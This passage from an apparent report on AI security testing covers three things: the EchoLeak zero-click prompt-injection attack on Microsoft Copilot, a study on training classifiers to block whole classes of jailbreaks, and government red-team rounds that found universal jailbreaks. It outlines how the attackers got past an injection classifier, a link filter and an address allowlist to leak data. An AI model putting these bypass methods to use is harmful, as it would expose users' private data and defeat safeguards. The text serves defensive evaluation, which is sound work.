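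*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that the display could load content only from approved addresses. The researchers disguised their instructions as ordinary business text, used a form of link that the filter missed, and relayed the data through an approved Microsoft service. Copilot had no permission to send email, but data could still leak when it displayed an answer.

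The case also shows why developers shouldn't simply multiply their safeguards' failure rates to estimate how many attacks will get past all of them. If three safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But the researchers could work on one safeguard at a time, keeping whatever succeeded, until they had designed an email that passed all three.

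Microsoft and Aim Security handled EchoLeak much like a flaw in ordinary software. The researchers reported it privately in January. Microsoft made some initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June it published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and the researchers published their findings the same day. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the full repair took five months and that publication waited until it was complete. A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May, possibly before the fix was ready.

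The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Conventional scoring works for this flaw because the result was ordinary data theft. The CVE format suits it less well, because the copy of the record held by GCVE, a vulnerability database, has only a dash for the affected version of Copilot. Security staff can't check that against the version their company uses, so they have to trust Microsoft that the fix has reached them.

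Microsoft fixed this serious flaw before the public learned of it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the attack gave victims no visible sign of a theft to report. Microsoft's records would be the best evidence, but outsiders can't examine them.

The repair didn't end this kind of attack. Willison called EchoLeak an extended version of thefts that people had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Copilot was probably one of those products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with a malicious email and ended with private data in a link, but the victim had to click it. About six months after that fix, Aim Security had a version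 that needed no click. When Amazon had a similar problem with its business assistant, it stopped displaying links in answers. Users lost a convenience, but Amazon no longer had to recognise every form a malicious link might take.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft added filters, including one that strips certain links and images from outside material. It also reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of messages from outside. Such a restriction is a stronger defence than filtering, but it would make the assistant much less useful to a salesperson whose customers are all outside the organisation.

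Reddy and Gujral recommend firmly separating trusted from untrusted text. One method they suggest is to mark outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This closely resembles spotlighting, which the search attack by Nasr and colleagues nearly always defeated. Separation is a good goal, but marking the text doesn't achieve it if the same model still reads everything and decides what to do.

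### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

For jailbreaks, where permissions help less, developers need filters that block more than the reported prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could learn to block a whole technique from one or a few examples. It argued that developers might do better to notice new jailbreaks and respond quickly than to look for an unbreakable defence. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release.

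Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak techniques, including prompts filled with examples of harmful answers, gradual persuasion over a long conversation, and requests written in code. They used them against three models protected by a classifier that checks each request. They then gave another language model an example of each technique that had worked. For each example, this model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals. The researchers trained the classifier on these attacks together with harmless requests.

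With one example of each technique, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by an average of 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also tested unfamiliar variants, for instance by switching to a different code or adding misspellings, and their success rate fell by 93.6%. An attack that worked half the time before the repair would now work 0.2% of the time in its familiar form, or about once in 500 tries, and 3.2% of the time as a variant, or about once in 31.

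When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar ones. With the full set, which included the invented attacks, the rate was about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for the system to block. These patterns worked well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants, as one would expect of a defence that depends on wording.

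The trained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But these came from a public collection of chats filtered to remove inappropriate content, so they probably included few of the borderline questions a toxicologist or security engineer might ask. The classifier had also trained on requests from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the good result.

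These results from 2024 are good evidence that a fix can extend beyond the reported prompt. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers tested fixed sets of variants and nobody searched the repaired classifier for blind spots. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the response works may design attacks around it. The method also depends on the developer noticing a successful jailbreak and on the first few successes doing little damage, so it suits a jailbreak for writing spam better than one whose first answer could help someone make a weapon.

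The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a company can often fix a reported jailbreak quickly, but the fix may leave similar jailbreaks working.

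### Whether repeated testing has hardened deployed systems

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described repairs they had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company took no more than one business day to fix the two ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities CAISI had found. An attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on other websites.

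OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse ran from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing began again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI addressed some weaknesses by training its classifiers further and others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, a problem that better classifiers could not have fixed.

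Anthropic describes a similar mixture of narrow and structural fixes. It patched a weakness that let testers bypass early classifiers with false annotations. When the testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying kind of flaw. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by repeatedly improving it. A fix that only lowers a jailbreak's success rate may therefore leave attackers with a useful starting point.

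Both companies chose what to disclose, and neither reported how often the attacks worked after the fixes. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did endorse the accounts as descriptions of "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. According to OpenAI, UK AISI also thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation warnings in the process. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one.

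UK AISI's own figures support the claim that some safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes what appears to be the same comparison and says his team took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one.

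The 40-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the increase may only show that the later model's developer had blocked that attack. UK AISI doesn't name the models, and if they come from different companies, the figure doesn't show that any one company improved its own safeguards. Seven hours is also not much work for a serious criminal group, unless monitoring interrupts the attack.

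Improvement has also been uneven. Davies says one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the gains mainly to targeted spending on classifiers and training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break in the contest his institute ran with Gray Swan. If he is right, developers can't rely on greater capability alone to fix old weaknesses.

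FAR.AI found the same unevenness when it tested four models in July 2026. Two withstood every combination of public techniques it tried. An automated search that combined techniques at random, with no human guidance, found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out that other developers already defend against these techniques. The weaknesses remained because some companies had not applied known fixes.

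Expert testers were still succeeding in 2026. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is slightly less than the seven-hour figure for biology, but the two aren't comparable because the subjects differ and, Davies says, his team's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever defences improved. If better tools had made the testers twice as fast, six hours in 2026 would correspond to 12 hours of their earlier work. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the evidence supports only the claim that attacks now take more effort for some harms at some companies.

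### A sound retest

Suppose Alder trains a classifier on the researcher's invitation, then sends the same invitation 300 more times, and it fails every time. Alder has good evidence that this invitation now works less than 1% of the time, but almost no evidence about whether a different invitation would work. A better retest would include invitations that Alder has never seen, which is why Transluce's policy lets its researchers hold some attacks back. It would also include testers who neither found the flaw nor wrote the fix, who know how the fix works, and who have a week to try to beat it.

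The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reported invitation succeeds | 180 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Rewordings that Alder never saw succeed | 150 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Invitations designed to beat the repair succeed | Not tested | 120 of 300 |
| Ordinary invitations blocked by mistake | 3 of 3,000 | 60 of 3,000 |

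In Alder's own test, shown in the first row, the flaw appears to be gone, but the held-back rewordings still work 20% of the time, so the classifier has learned mostly the reported wording. Someone who knows about the repair succeeds 40% of the time. A customer who receives 50 ordinary invitations a week now loses an average of one a week.

The ordinary invitations should include some that resemble the attack, such as one in which a client asks for a list of free times next week. If the testers used only invitations to birthday lunches, they could miss the people for whom the fix causes the most trouble.

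After these results, Alder might decide to limit where the assistant can send appointments. It would then learn little from testing more wordings. The new testers should look for other ways to get appointments out, as Aim Security did with Copilot, and check whether the app applies the limit everywhere. If the phone app enforces it but the website doesn't, the thief can still target people who use the website.

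Alder also has to make sure that the repair hasn't undone an earlier one. If it fixed a flaw involving shared documents in the spring, retraining the model in the autumn could bring that flaw back, and so could loosening the classifier after customers complain about lost invitations. Alder should therefore run all its saved attacks after every change.

The tests have to cover the version that customers use. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. But The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying how well the final safeguards worked. The updates may have been effective, but the public has only OpenAI's assurance, even though the earlier test had shown the value of an independent check.

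A developer is poorly placed to judge whether its own fix worked, since it chose the fix and would like to be finished with it. Davies said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that his team usually shares its findings with the companies, which "try to fix it, report something back to us". That report is useful, but it can't replace another attempt to break the system by the people who broke it the first time, and preferably by a different team as well.

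Outside testers can't insist on that second attempt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, even for FAR.AI, the companies set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a finding. Testers can also lose early access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to UK AISI first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute was due to receive the model later and could still find flaws then, but it couldn't check before the release whether the repairs it had helped Anthropic make to earlier models still worked in the new one.
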